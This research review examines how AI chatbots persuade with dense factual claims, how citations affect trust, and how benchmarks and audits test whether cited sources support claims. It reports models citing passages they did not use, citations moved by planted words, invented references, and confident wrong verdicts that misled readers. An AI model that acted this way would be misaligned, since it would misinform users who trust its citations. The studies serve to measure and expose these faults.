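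The software that judged accuracy makes mistakes, which would make any real relationship between the two look weaker. But these mistakes are very unlikely to have reduced a strong relationship to 0.05, because the earlier version of the method agreed closely with professional fact-checkers.

The theory of random checks assumed that a judge has no idea where the false claim is. These readers seem to fit that assumption fairly well, at least for the claims that models make about British policy in a chat of about 15 minutes.

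The effects had largely faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. A single conversation full of claims seems to have little lasting effect, but it matters more for a decision made soon afterwards, such as a council vote the same evening.

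### A denser model and a warning about its purpose

Newer models may make more claims per message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 issues from the 2025 experiments. They reused the instruction to persuade with facts and the method of counting and checking claims from those experiments. The model made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments.

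Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the newer model is the most obvious explanation but say they can't be certain, because they didn't compare the two models under controlled conditions. Their caution is justified because part of the gap would probably exist even if the model had not changed. The 0.70 is an average over all eight instructions, and the instruction to use facts produced the most claims in the 2025 experiments too.

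Accuracy was much higher than in 2025. The checker rated 95.7% of the claims as accurate, and more than half of the rest scored exactly 50, on the borderline. Arguments dense with claims can therefore be accurate, although this result comes from one model, and the checker compared its claims against a web that had changed since 2025.

The experiment mainly tested warnings. One group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. The label made no difference, probably because 98% of the people without it had worked that out anyway. Another group saw the label and also read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, with the first part of those instructions quoted word for word. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, half the 12.6-point shift in the group with no label. They also reported arguing against the chatbot in their heads more often.

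The warning reduced persuasion without changing the number of claims, which makes it easier to apply than a claim limit. But it is also imprecise, since nearly all the claims that people resisted were accurate. A reader who knows that an argument is one-sided learns to distrust it as a whole, but still cannot tell which parts are false.

### What citations do to trust

The instruction to use facts tells the model to "cite specific studies and expert opinions", but these experiments included no check on claims before readers saw them. A grounding rule would add that check. It would also put more citations in front of readers, and citations affect how people read whether or not anyone opens them.

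For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited about 300 people in March 2024 to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were at most three sentences long. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Among those who saw citations, a randomly chosen group got irrelevant links taken from other people's questions.

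People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation increased trust as much as five. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did, evidently because some readers noticed that something was wrong.

Participants checked a citation with the mouse in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or just under 10%. More than half of the participants never checked any. Those who did check gave lower ratings. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted, and the results don't show which.

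Even the relevant links would not have met a strict grounding rule. The researchers searched Google for GPT-4's finished answers and attached the top results, and nobody confirmed that the pages supported the answers. The results therefore show how people respond to the presence of citations.

Larger studies of preferences have found similar results. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked two anonymous models with web search their own questions and picked the better answer. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning. Longer answers won more often (a coefficient of 0.334), as did answers with more citations (0.209).

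For about 800 of the conversations, a language model also judged whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. In the usual form of this statistical model, either coefficient means that an answer one unit higher on the scale for that kind of citation would win about 57% of the time against an otherwise identical answer.

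Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An answer with many good or bad citations may come from a system that searched more widely and wrote something more useful. Ding's experiment assigned citations at random, so it is better evidence of cause, but it was much smaller and used very short answers.

Two studies of questions about scientific literature found more encouraging results. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar voting platform, users clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, and the number of citations mattered less than in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. They also marked down answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list.

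Readers can see a mismatch between the text and the reference list on the page, but they usually have to open a source to see whether it supports a claim, and Ding's participants rarely did. This may explain part of the difference between the studies. People who ask research questions may also know the literature well enough to recognise a citation that doesn't belong. A councillor who has never read a transport study and sees only a number in brackets would have neither advantage. Printing the relevant passage beside each claim would at least prompt her to consider whether the source supports it.

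### Evidence behind a wrong verdict

A real, relevant citation can still lead the reader to a false conclusion. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ED2D, a system that decides whether a news claim is true. Two teams of GPT-4o agents debate the claim using passages that a module fetches from Wikipedia, and a panel of model judges gives the verdict. On 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, ED2D was right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor, which held debates without fetching evidence.

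The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half saw only claims ED2D had got right, and the other half saw only claims it had got wrong. Within each half, some people read the claims alone, while others also saw ED2D's verdict with its full debate and evidence, the article by Snopes's editors, or both. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

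| Claims | Claim alone | With ED2D | With Snopes | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, ED2D right | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, ED2D right | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, ED2D wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, ED2D wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was wrong, it misled people about as much as it helped them when it was right. It also made expert fact-checks less effective. People's accuracy on false claims was 81.2% when they read only the correct Snopes article and 68.0% when they also read ED2D's mistaken case. These errors occurred even though the researchers had warned everyone that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and paid bonuses for correct answers.

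Weighted by how often ED2D is right, the figures imply that it would raise readers' accuracy by about 8 points on average compared with reading the claim alone. But in the 22% of cases where ED2D is wrong, fewer readers would judge the claim correctly than if they had read only the claim.

Each condition had only 25 people, though each person judged 20 claims. No group saw a verdict alone or a debate without evidence, so the experiment can't show how much of the persuasion came from the evidence. It does show that attaching evidence did not protect readers from a wrong conclusion. Earlier experiments found that hearing both sides helped human judges. ED2D's readers could also read both sides, but their debate already had a declared winner, which may have discouraged them from weighing the arguments themselves.

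### Can dense information leave readers better informed?

Persuasion by many claims may also benefit readers, since people ought to change their minds when they learn relevant facts, and a limit on claims could keep some of those facts from them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that whether readers benefit depends on how accurate the AI is, what they would otherwise have read, and whether they can absorb a rapid stream of claims.

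Some evidence supports the reply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved opinions by more than 12 points with claims that were almost all accurate. After the main task, Han and colleagues also asked people to judge ten new claims without explanations. Those who had read ED2D's debates judged 75.9% of the claims correctly, compared with 66.9% for those who had read nothing, so they seem to have learned something about assessing claims. However, this group had only seen cases that ED2D got right, and nobody tested what people learn from the cases it got wrong.

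The evidence from the persuasion experiments is weaker than it looks. People said they learned more from the uncapped AI, but they felt they had learned just as much from false claims as from true ones, so their sense of learning is a poor guide to what they learned. In the 2025 figures, a reader met about 15 or 16 accurate claims in the most persuasive conversations, over three times as many as in an average conversation, but also about seven times as many false ones. If she remembered one claim at random, the chance that it was false would have been about 30%, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

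The 95.7% figure suggests that better models could fix the accuracy problem. The case for limiting claims would then rest on how long readers need to check them and on which claims the model selects. The models in these experiments were told to argue for one side. A councillor who reads 37 accurate claims in favour of a congestion charge will learn a lot about it, but may still not learn that shops in one city lost customers. Cutting the list to 12 claims would make it easier to check, but would not add the claim about lost customers.

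## Benchmarks that score claim counts, length and grounding

The persuasion experiments counted claims to explain why people changed their minds, while some benchmarks count them to score models. A 2025 debating contest included both a limit on arguments and a test of grounding in its scoring.

### A contest with both rules

Touché is a series of contests, running since 2020, for software that works with arguments. Its web page *Retrieval-Augmented Debating 2025* gives the rules of a new debating task. A simulated user states an opinion, such as "School uniforms are a good thing", and the system argues against it. The user then attacks the system's replies, and the system either defends them or attacks back. The test debates used 100 opinions, and the system gave five replies of at most 60 words in each debate.

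Systems had to build their replies from a fixed collection of about 300,000 arguments from about 1,500 debates (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of Touché 2025*). Each entry lists one claim that the argument supports and one that it attacks. Where the original debates gave only one of the two, the organisers added the other, often a negation written by a language model.

The entries are things people said in debates, and nobody vouches for their accuracy or reasoning. One argument for putting pineapple on pizza reads, "It's no coincidence that pineapple and pizza both start with pi." A reply that repeated this would count as grounded. The contest therefore tests whether a system keeps to its sources, even if those sources are poor.

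### Grice's maxims as scoring rules

The scoring criteria come from the philosopher Paul Grice, who described in 1975 what people expect of each other in a cooperative conversation. His four maxims are, roughly, to say as much as the conversation needs and no more (Quantity), to avoid saying things you believe false or lack evidence for (Quality), to be relevant (Relation) and to be clear (Manner). Kiesel and colleagues turned each maxim into a yes-or-no question about a reply:

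- **Quantity:** Does the reply contain at least one argument, and at most one attack and one defence?
- **Quality:** Can a reader deduce the reply from the arguments that the system retrieved?
- **Relation:** Does the reply fit the conversation and take the opposite side from the user?
- **Manner:** Is the reply clear and precise?

Quantity limits claims with a minimum as well as a maximum. It is looser than a limit of two claims, because one attack can contain several claims. Quality is a grounding rule. Grice's maxim concerns what speakers believe and what evidence they have, whereas the contest compares two texts, so a system can fail by adding a true fact that the collection doesn't contain.

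### Copying the evidence or answering the opponent

Two teams entered the contest. One ran six commercial models with the same prompt. The other used a small Llama 3 model that planned its answer, searched the collection, selected arguments and wrote the reply in separate steps. The organisers added a baseline that searched for an argument attacking the user's latest statement and returned the top result word for word. The table gives the share of replies that met each criterion.

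| System | Quantity | Quality | Relation | Manner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 17% | 82% | 84% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 26% | 74% | 67% | 65% |
| Baseline (copied argument) | 35% | 100% | 32% | 80% | 62% |
| Llama 3, in steps | 70% | 2% | 86% | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% | 7% | 80% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41% | 31% | 87% | 9% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 2% | 86% | 58% | 42% |
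| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 5% | 94% | 17% | 38% |

The baseline always met Quality because a copied argument follows trivially from itself. But the argument came from a different conversation, so it often failed to answer what the user had just said. This probably also explains the low Quantity score. The baseline's replies averaged only 23 words in a small test, so they were unlikely to contain too many arguments. More likely, many contained no attack or defence that made sense at that point in the debate.

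The language models, by contrast, had to combine and adapt the retrieved arguments to answer the user, and each change could add something the arguments didn't contain. The winning team's prompt told the models to base their arguments strictly on the evidence, but also to include facts, examples or data that would strengthen the case. It also told them not to cite anything, so a reader could not have checked the replies against the collection.

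The Quality criterion applies to the whole reply, so GPT-4.1's score of 17% does not mean that it made up 83% of what it wrote. If a reply makes four statements and each independently has a 64% chance of following from the evidence, all four follow only about 17% of the time.

GPT-4.1 won because the ranking averages the four criteria, so its strength on Quantity made up for its weakness on Quality. A reader may instead want replies that meet all four. No system can do that more often than it meets its worst criterion, so the share of replies that met all four is at most 17% for GPT-4.1, 9% for Claude Opus 4 and 32% for the baseline. The baseline's true share could be much lower, since the replies that met Relation may have failed another criterion.

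The results also show that a word limit does little to limit the number of arguments in a reply. Before the contest, the winning team measured 18 replies from each model (Miyaguchi, Johnston and Potdar, 2025, *DS@GT at Touché*). GPT-4.1 averaged 54 words and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 53, yet in the contest GPT-4.1 met Quantity 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 met it 35% of the time. Both had the same prompt, which capped replies at 60 words but never mentioned the rule of one attack and one defence, so the contest doesn't show how well models follow that rule when told about it.

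### Who scored the replies?

Teams could also submit graders to judge the systems' replies. Kiesel and colleagues write that human experts judged the replies in a random subset of 20 debates, and that the grader that best matched the experts on each criterion then scored the systems on it. This would be a concern for the Quality scores, because none of the 13 submitted graders matched the experts well on that criterion.

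The scores in the table above appear to come from the experts' labels. The organisers included an "always yes" grader that passes every reply, so its precision equals the share of replies that the experts passed. That share was 57% for Quantity, 24% for Quality, 78% for Relation and 52% for Manner. The eight systems' average scores on each measure are almost identical to these figures. An automatic grader would have given very different averages. On Quality, "always yes" would have scored every system at 100%, and the best submitted grader would have passed about 70% of all replies instead of 24%.

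This makes the table more trustworthy, though the sample is small. If the experts judged 20 debates for each system, each score comes from 100 replies, and GPT-4.1's 17% has a margin of error of at least 7 points. That margin is too large to tell whether GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro was better grounded, but the gap between either of them and the baseline is too large to be chance.

### Why the graders failed on Quality

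The contest ranked graders by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of replies a grader passed that deserved to pass) with recall (the share of deserving replies that it passed). The "always yes" grader had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 1 on Quality, for an F1 of 0.38. The best submitted grader scored 0.30.

F1 favors a grader that passes everything, so scoring below "always yes" doesn't by itself show that a grader is bad. The graders' precision is a more serious problem. Every submitted grader had a precision between 0.15 and 0.20 on Quality, below the 0.24 expected from passing replies at random. This means that a reply a grader approved was less likely to follow from the evidence than one picked at random.

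The baseline explains much of this. It produced one eighth of the replies but more than half of those that met Quality, so a grader that gave low scores to its blunt, copied sentences was bound to do badly. Miyaguchi and colleagues' prompt defined quality as logical, well-structured reasoning with credible and well-supported claims, which favours fluent replies. The prompt also included the user's argument and the system's reply but not the retrieved arguments, so the graders couldn't tell whether a reply followed from the evidence.

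The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models can check grounding, but better evidence that a score labelled "quality" can measure something unrelated or even opposed to grounding.

### Graders that agree with each other

Because human labels are expensive, Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, tested whether a verdict can be trusted when several graders agree on it. They used the contest's 4,000 replies after the organisers had released the scores. The six commercial models gave similar scores, with correlations between pairs of graders mostly from 0.65 to 0.91 on Quantity, Quality and Relation. Models from the same company agreed especially closely, with an average correlation of 0.84 for the two Claude models and 0.77 for the two GPT models.

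Agreement among the six graders was a poor predictor of the official labels. In one debate about whether the Earth is flat, the simulated user argued that photos from space show it is not. GPT-4.1 should have opposed the user, but it agreed and added that measurements at sea and the stars visible from each hemisphere also show a round Earth. All six graders passed this reply on all four criteria, including Relation, which requires the reply to take the opposite side, while the official annotators failed it on all four.

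The example also suggests that annotators may sometimes have failed a reply on everything because of one fault, which would make the Quality scores too low. Agreeing with the user breaks the Relation rule, but it doesn't make a reply unclear or ungrounded, and one of the retrieved arguments did include the point that pictures from space show the Earth isn't flat. Such errors can't explain most of GPT-4.1's Quality failures, though. It failed Relation in 18% of its replies and Quality in 83%, so at least 65% of its replies failed Quality while arguing for the correct side.

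Miyaguchi and Johnston also used a statistical method that estimates each grader's accuracy without an answer key, using only the pattern of agreement among graders. For Quality, the estimated accuracy averaged 0.687, while the graders' average F1 against the official labels was 0.244. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, and the gap between them depends partly on how many replies deserve to pass. For a fairer comparison, the published precision and recall figures imply that the six commercial graders matched the official Quality verdict on only about 28% of replies. Some of the remaining gap comes from where each method sets the pass mark.

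Combining the six graders this way ranked the debating systems exactly as a simple average of their scores did. Adding the other team's Llama graders changed the ranking more, because they made different mistakes, though they weren't better graders overall. The researchers then adjusted the method to account for graders that tend to agree, such as two models from one company, but its accuracy estimates matched the official results only slightly better.

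Miyaguchi and Johnston recommend splitting Quality into separate questions about factual accuracy, support from the evidence, valid reasoning and usefulness in the debate. With a single broad question, graders may agree that a reply sounds plausible without any of them checking the evidence.

### Grading long arguments with the evidence in view

The contest's graders judged replies of 60 words or fewer. In *ConQRet*, Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025) studied graders of much longer arguments, which averaged 32 sentences, and gave the graders the evidence to read. They took 98 controversial topics from ProCon.org, which publishes expert-written cases for and against positions such as mandatory vaccination. They collected about 6,500 of the web pages that the site's writers had cited.

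They first tested the graders on an older set of 320 arguments that experts had rated. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Crowd workers reached 0.43 with the experts on overall quality. GPT-4o reached 0.48 when the researchers averaged its ratings over three prompts that listed the criteria in different orders. Its ratings changed substantially with the order. Both scores are low, since Krippendorff advised against drawing even tentative conclusions from values below about 0.67.

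On the new arguments, the grader agreed with human annotators much more when it had to consider the evidence. Agreement was 0.18 when it rated quality alone, 0.40 when the same prompt also made it rate the evidence, and 0.43 when it rated each document separately.

Rating documents separately also measured the relevance of the evidence far more accurately. Dhole and colleagues replaced some retrieved documents with random ones and compared two kinds of grader against the true share of relevant documents.

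| Documents replaced | Truly relevant | One overall rating | Separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 92% | 55% |
| 20% | 25% | 82% | 35% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% | 17% |
| 70% | 4% | 82% | 6% |

The overall rating hardly changed when nearly all the evidence was irrelevant. If a councillor's model attached fifteen web pages to its case for a congestion charge and only two were about congestion charging, this kind of grader could still rate the evidence as good.

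To test grounding, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite some sentences in the expert-written arguments so that they contradicted the cited documents. The graders' scores fell when 5 sentences (16% of an average argument) were false and fell again when 20 (63%) were. But the graders could not reliably distinguish smaller differences, such as 2 false sentences from 5.

Dhole and colleagues conclude that their graders align strongly with human evaluations, but in their analysis they write that graders controlled only by a prompt cannot reliably judge grounding or overall quality. Their results fit the second, more cautious statement better. A score for a whole argument can show that a third of it is invented, but readers usually need to know whether a particular sentence is invented. The graders were models from 2024, and newer ones may be more sensitive.

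### Does a longer answer contain more errors?

A limit on length would be easier to justify if models made a larger share of errors in longer answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this by asking GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, in 100 to 500 words. The model had no documents to consult. Software then split each answer into facts, checked them against Wikipedia, and searched Google for any that Wikipedia didn't support.

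In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. In the descriptions, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

A reader meets far more errors in the longer text, although precision drops by only four points. If 100 words contain 12 facts, the short biography has 0.66 errors on average and the long one, with 60 facts, has 5.7, nearly nine times as many. The number of facts accounts for a factor of five, and the higher error rate for a factor of 1.7. A cap on length would therefore prevent many errors even if precision stayed constant.

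The cap also removes true facts. If the long biography includes everything in the short one, the extra 400 words are about 89.5% accurate, so cutting them loses more than eight true facts for every false one.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the falling precision. One was that early errors lead to later ones. To test this, they replaced a correct detail in the first sentence, such as a birth date, with a false one and had GPT-4o continue. The precision of the later sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. A false fact made the next one slightly more likely to be false, but the effect quickly disappeared.

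Another explanation was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. To test this, the researchers asked for a section on a person's early life, followed by 200 words on their career. When the first section was lengthened from 100 to about 400 words, the precision of the career section barely changed, going from 92.5% to 92.3%.

They concluded that the main cause is "facts exhaustion", in which the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then fills the remaining space with less certain details. To test this, they compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split equally between two parts. Splitting the words raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

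The explanation is plausible, but the checker could have produced part of the pattern. It counts a fact as an error if neither Wikipedia nor a single Google search supports it, and obscure true facts are the hardest to find. If longer biographies contain more of these facts, the checker will wrongly count more errors in them. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts overall, but its accuracy may have differed between short and long answers.

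The experiment also used one model released in 2024, and the newer chatbot in the warning-label experiment made many claims with few errors. Access to sources should also help when a model doesn't know enough, but the sources may not contain enough either. A model asked for twenty points on a subject covered by one short report has to stretch the report, repeat itself or make things up.

### Claim budgets for comments on US regulations

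For a policy argument, it is harder to tell which points a limit leaves out. In the United States, federal agencies publish proposed rules, invite the public to comment, and must respond to significant comments before the rules become final. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million of these comments and builds a benchmark from 558 proposed rules. A model reads a proposed rule and suggests how it should change, and a second model checks which of the first model's claims match those that people made in their comments.

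Spangher and colleagues' precision score is the share of the model's claims that at least one human commenter also made. "Overlap" is a clearer name, because the score doesn't measure correctness, and a true and useful point that nobody had raised would lower it. Their recall score is the share of human claims that the model also made.

They compared models' comments under budgets of *k* claims, raising *k* in steps from 5. Coverage rose with the budget and levelled off at around 35 to 50 claims. Overlap changed by less than 0.4 percentage points across all budgets.

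A claim on a short list was no more likely to match a human concern than one on a long list, which is discouraging for small claim budgets. If a model could pick out the points that matter most to people, it would keep those under a budget of 5, and the overlap would be higher than under a budget of 50. With an overlap of about 20%, a budget of 5 yields about one claim that somebody actually made, and a budget of 50 yields about ten.

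In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write as each of seven kinds of commenter, such as a company or a labour union, and pooled the results. This changed overlap by up to 2.2 points, more than five times as much as the claim budgets did. GPT-5's overlap rose from 18.1% to 20.3% and its coverage from 37.8% to 60.4%. Most of the models wrote three to six times as many claims in this test, which Spangher and colleagues give as the main reason for the higher coverage. The effects on overlap differ because the budgets changed only the number of claims, while this test also changed the instructions, but neither effect was large. Coverage kept rising when the models took on other points of view, which suggests that it levelled off at 35 to 50 claims because a model finds only so much to say from one point of view.

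Giving the models evidence had a larger effect on overlap but reduced coverage. The researchers built a database of studies, statutes and other facts cited in comments on other proposals, and gave the models the three most relevant entries. GPT-5's overlap rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, but its coverage fell from 37.8% to 28.6%. GPT-5 mini's overlap rose less, from 19.6% to 21.2%, and its coverage fell about as much, from 40.4% to 31.7%. The models may have focused their comments on the points the evidence covered. Nobody checked whether the models' claims followed from the evidence, so the experiment tested the effect of supplying evidence, not of enforcing grounding.

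The overlap scores look low partly because the standard is strict. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims made a different point about a topic that commenters had raised, and only 8% to 17% were on topics that no commenter had mentioned. Some of the mismatches arise because models tend to argue about different things than people do. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims, and 0.8% drew on experience, compared with 5.8%. A claim that draws on experience might be a bus driver's account of how a charge affected her route.

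Without a budget, the models wrote 46 claims per proposal, close to the human median of 48. But they wrote about as many claims on proposals that had drawn little comment as on those that had drawn a lot. These results suggest that if a claim limit should depend on the question, someone other than the model has to set it.

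## Tests and audits of whether citations support the claims

Researchers other than the *DOCKET* team have checked whether models' claims follow from their sources. Some alter the documents a model reads and see whether its citations change. Others audit products in use by comparing their answers with the sources they cite. Judges have also looked up the cases cited in lawyers' briefs and found that some did not exist.

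### Planting words to move a citation

A reader can't tell from an answer whether the model used the source it cites, so Wallat and colleagues tested this by changing the documents. They reasoned that if adding irrelevant text doesn't change the answer, it shouldn't change a faithful citation either.

Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to write answers with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it without context to a different passage, and asked the question again. If the model now cited the altered passage for that phrase, it was probably matching words instead of relying on what the passage said.

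When the researchers altered a randomly chosen document, the model cited it 12% of the time. The share rose to 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and to 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

In September 2026, *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan) repeated the test on Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One question asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had not mentioned him. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although it still had the article about Ledger.

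### A control for the planted words

A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran each question without them too, and subtracted:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the second term is always zero. The researchers plant words in a passage that the model did not cite for the claim. Removing those words restores the original documents, so with identical settings the model repeats its original answer. They also swapped in a passage from an unrelated question. Without planted words, models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

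When the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, counting any citation of it. In the control, without planting, it cited the passage 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it cited. The rate after planting is therefore not, by itself, evidence of widespread unfaithfulness. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right claim, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

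The table gives the attributable rates from the main version. The three right-hand columns are for search agents, models trained to look things up before answering.

| Questions | Documents | Qwen2.5 | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
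| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results for Qwen2.5 as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That figure fits two of the three sets, but the pooled rate for all three is about one in eight (145 of 1,123 claims). The rate on web pages is about one in 35.

These rates are far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found, and the new control can't explain the gap because it is zero in this version. Part of the gap arises because Wallat and colleagues counted only the answers in which the original phrase reappeared, 63% to 70% of the total. Counting every answer would lower their rate to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the different models, prompts and planted phrases, so neither figure is a general rate for language models.

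Both figures give the share of citations that move when someone plants words in a passage, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. A model that answered from memory and then attached the right passage would pass the test if that passage still looked like the best match. The test can also fail a model unfairly. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted words really are in the altered passage, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan did not check any cases by hand to see how often this happened.

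### Rewarding correct answers does not fix citations

The three search agents started as copies of Qwen2.5. Their developers then trained them with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan examined whether this training also made citations more faithful and found no sign that it did.

Search-R1 and ReSearch differed from Qwen2.5 by at most about four points on any set of questions, and chance could explain every difference. R-Search did slightly worse on all four sets. Its rate on web pages was 3 points higher, which is unlikely to be chance. The study could reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one.

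The result fits what the developers rewarded. A model that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still earns the full reward, so training doesn't encourage better citations. The test may also have put the agents at a disadvantage, because their developers had trained them to run several searches of their own, but the researchers gave every model the same five passages. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

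Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words in passages during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them. The check would take little compute because it doesn't need a model as a grader. But the researchers always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could learn to ignore the ends of passages without relying on the documents any more than before. Developers would need to vary the position of the words and then test the model in some other way.

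### Looking for the decision to cite inside the model

The planting test examines only a model's inputs and outputs. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) instead examined the internal calculations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

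They then copied the output of one internal component from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. This technique is called activation patching. The score is

(preference after copying − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying a component into the run with the irrelevant document raises the preference to −2, the score is 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25, so that component restores a quarter of the difference.

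Disrupting one component removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model seems to cite only when several conditions are met at once.

One of those conditions is that a name in the question also appears in the document. Early in its processing, the model marks "Uganda" in the question as such a name. Although the question is identical in both runs, copying the values for this word between runs was enough to restore or break the citation. The values at the point where the model writes its answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers expected. They conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, and that its decision to cite may run alongside the process that produces the answer instead of resulting from it.

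Their experiment can't fully establish this. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name was a good guide to whether a document held the answer. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

Some of the model's components affect how much it cites. Strengthening some of these by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, and weakening others by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. But strengthening the components across the whole set of questions also made the model cite irrelevant documents slightly more often. Adjusting them seems to control how readily the model cites more than it makes the citations faithful.

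### When the source supports the claim anyway

Once the councillor has checked a claim against its source, it hardly matters whether the model used that source. If she checks ten of forty citations at random and all ten support their claims, most of the others probably do too, whatever process produced them.

A citation is faithful if the system actually used the cited source to produce its answer. This matters when a user relies on the system in conditions she hasn't checked. Suppose she has used it for a year and always found its citations sound, and last month a neighbouring city raised its congestion charge from £8 to £10. A system that reads the city's website will report £10, but one that answers from memory may report £8 and cite the same page because it mentions the charge. Her earlier checks couldn't distinguish the two systems because the website and the model's memory agreed at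 the time. Wallat and colleagues propose testing for this by changing the relevant fact in the document and seeing whether the model changes its answer or turns to other evidence.

### Audits of invented sources

Auditors of working products see only the finished answer, so they mostly ask whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim.

Invented sources were common in models that wrote references from memory. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* describes a test of a chat tool based on GPT-4, in which medical librarians looked up all 162 references in 66 randomly chosen answers. They could confirm the existence of only 60 (37%). The librarians had not asked the tool for references, and some of those they couldn't confirm may have been garbled references to real papers.

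Newer systems that search for sources do much better. *BizSage* (2026) compared BizSage, a research system for business topics, with rival systems at writing literature surveys. Every citation in twenty surveys from each system was looked up in Crossref, and people reviewed the ones that didn't match. They found no invented works among BizSage's 894 citations, five among InternAgent-1.5's, and two among EvoScientist's. These results call for caution because the developers were auditing their own product against its competitors, although anyone can repeat the Crossref lookups.

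The two audits cover different fields and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. But they do suggest that checking whether a cited source exists will catch fewer errors as systems get better at searching.

### Audits of sources that do not support the claim

SourceCheckup is an automated audit of medical answers written by language models. It generates the questions, splits each answer into statements, and has a language model decide whether the cited sources support them. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly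 half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

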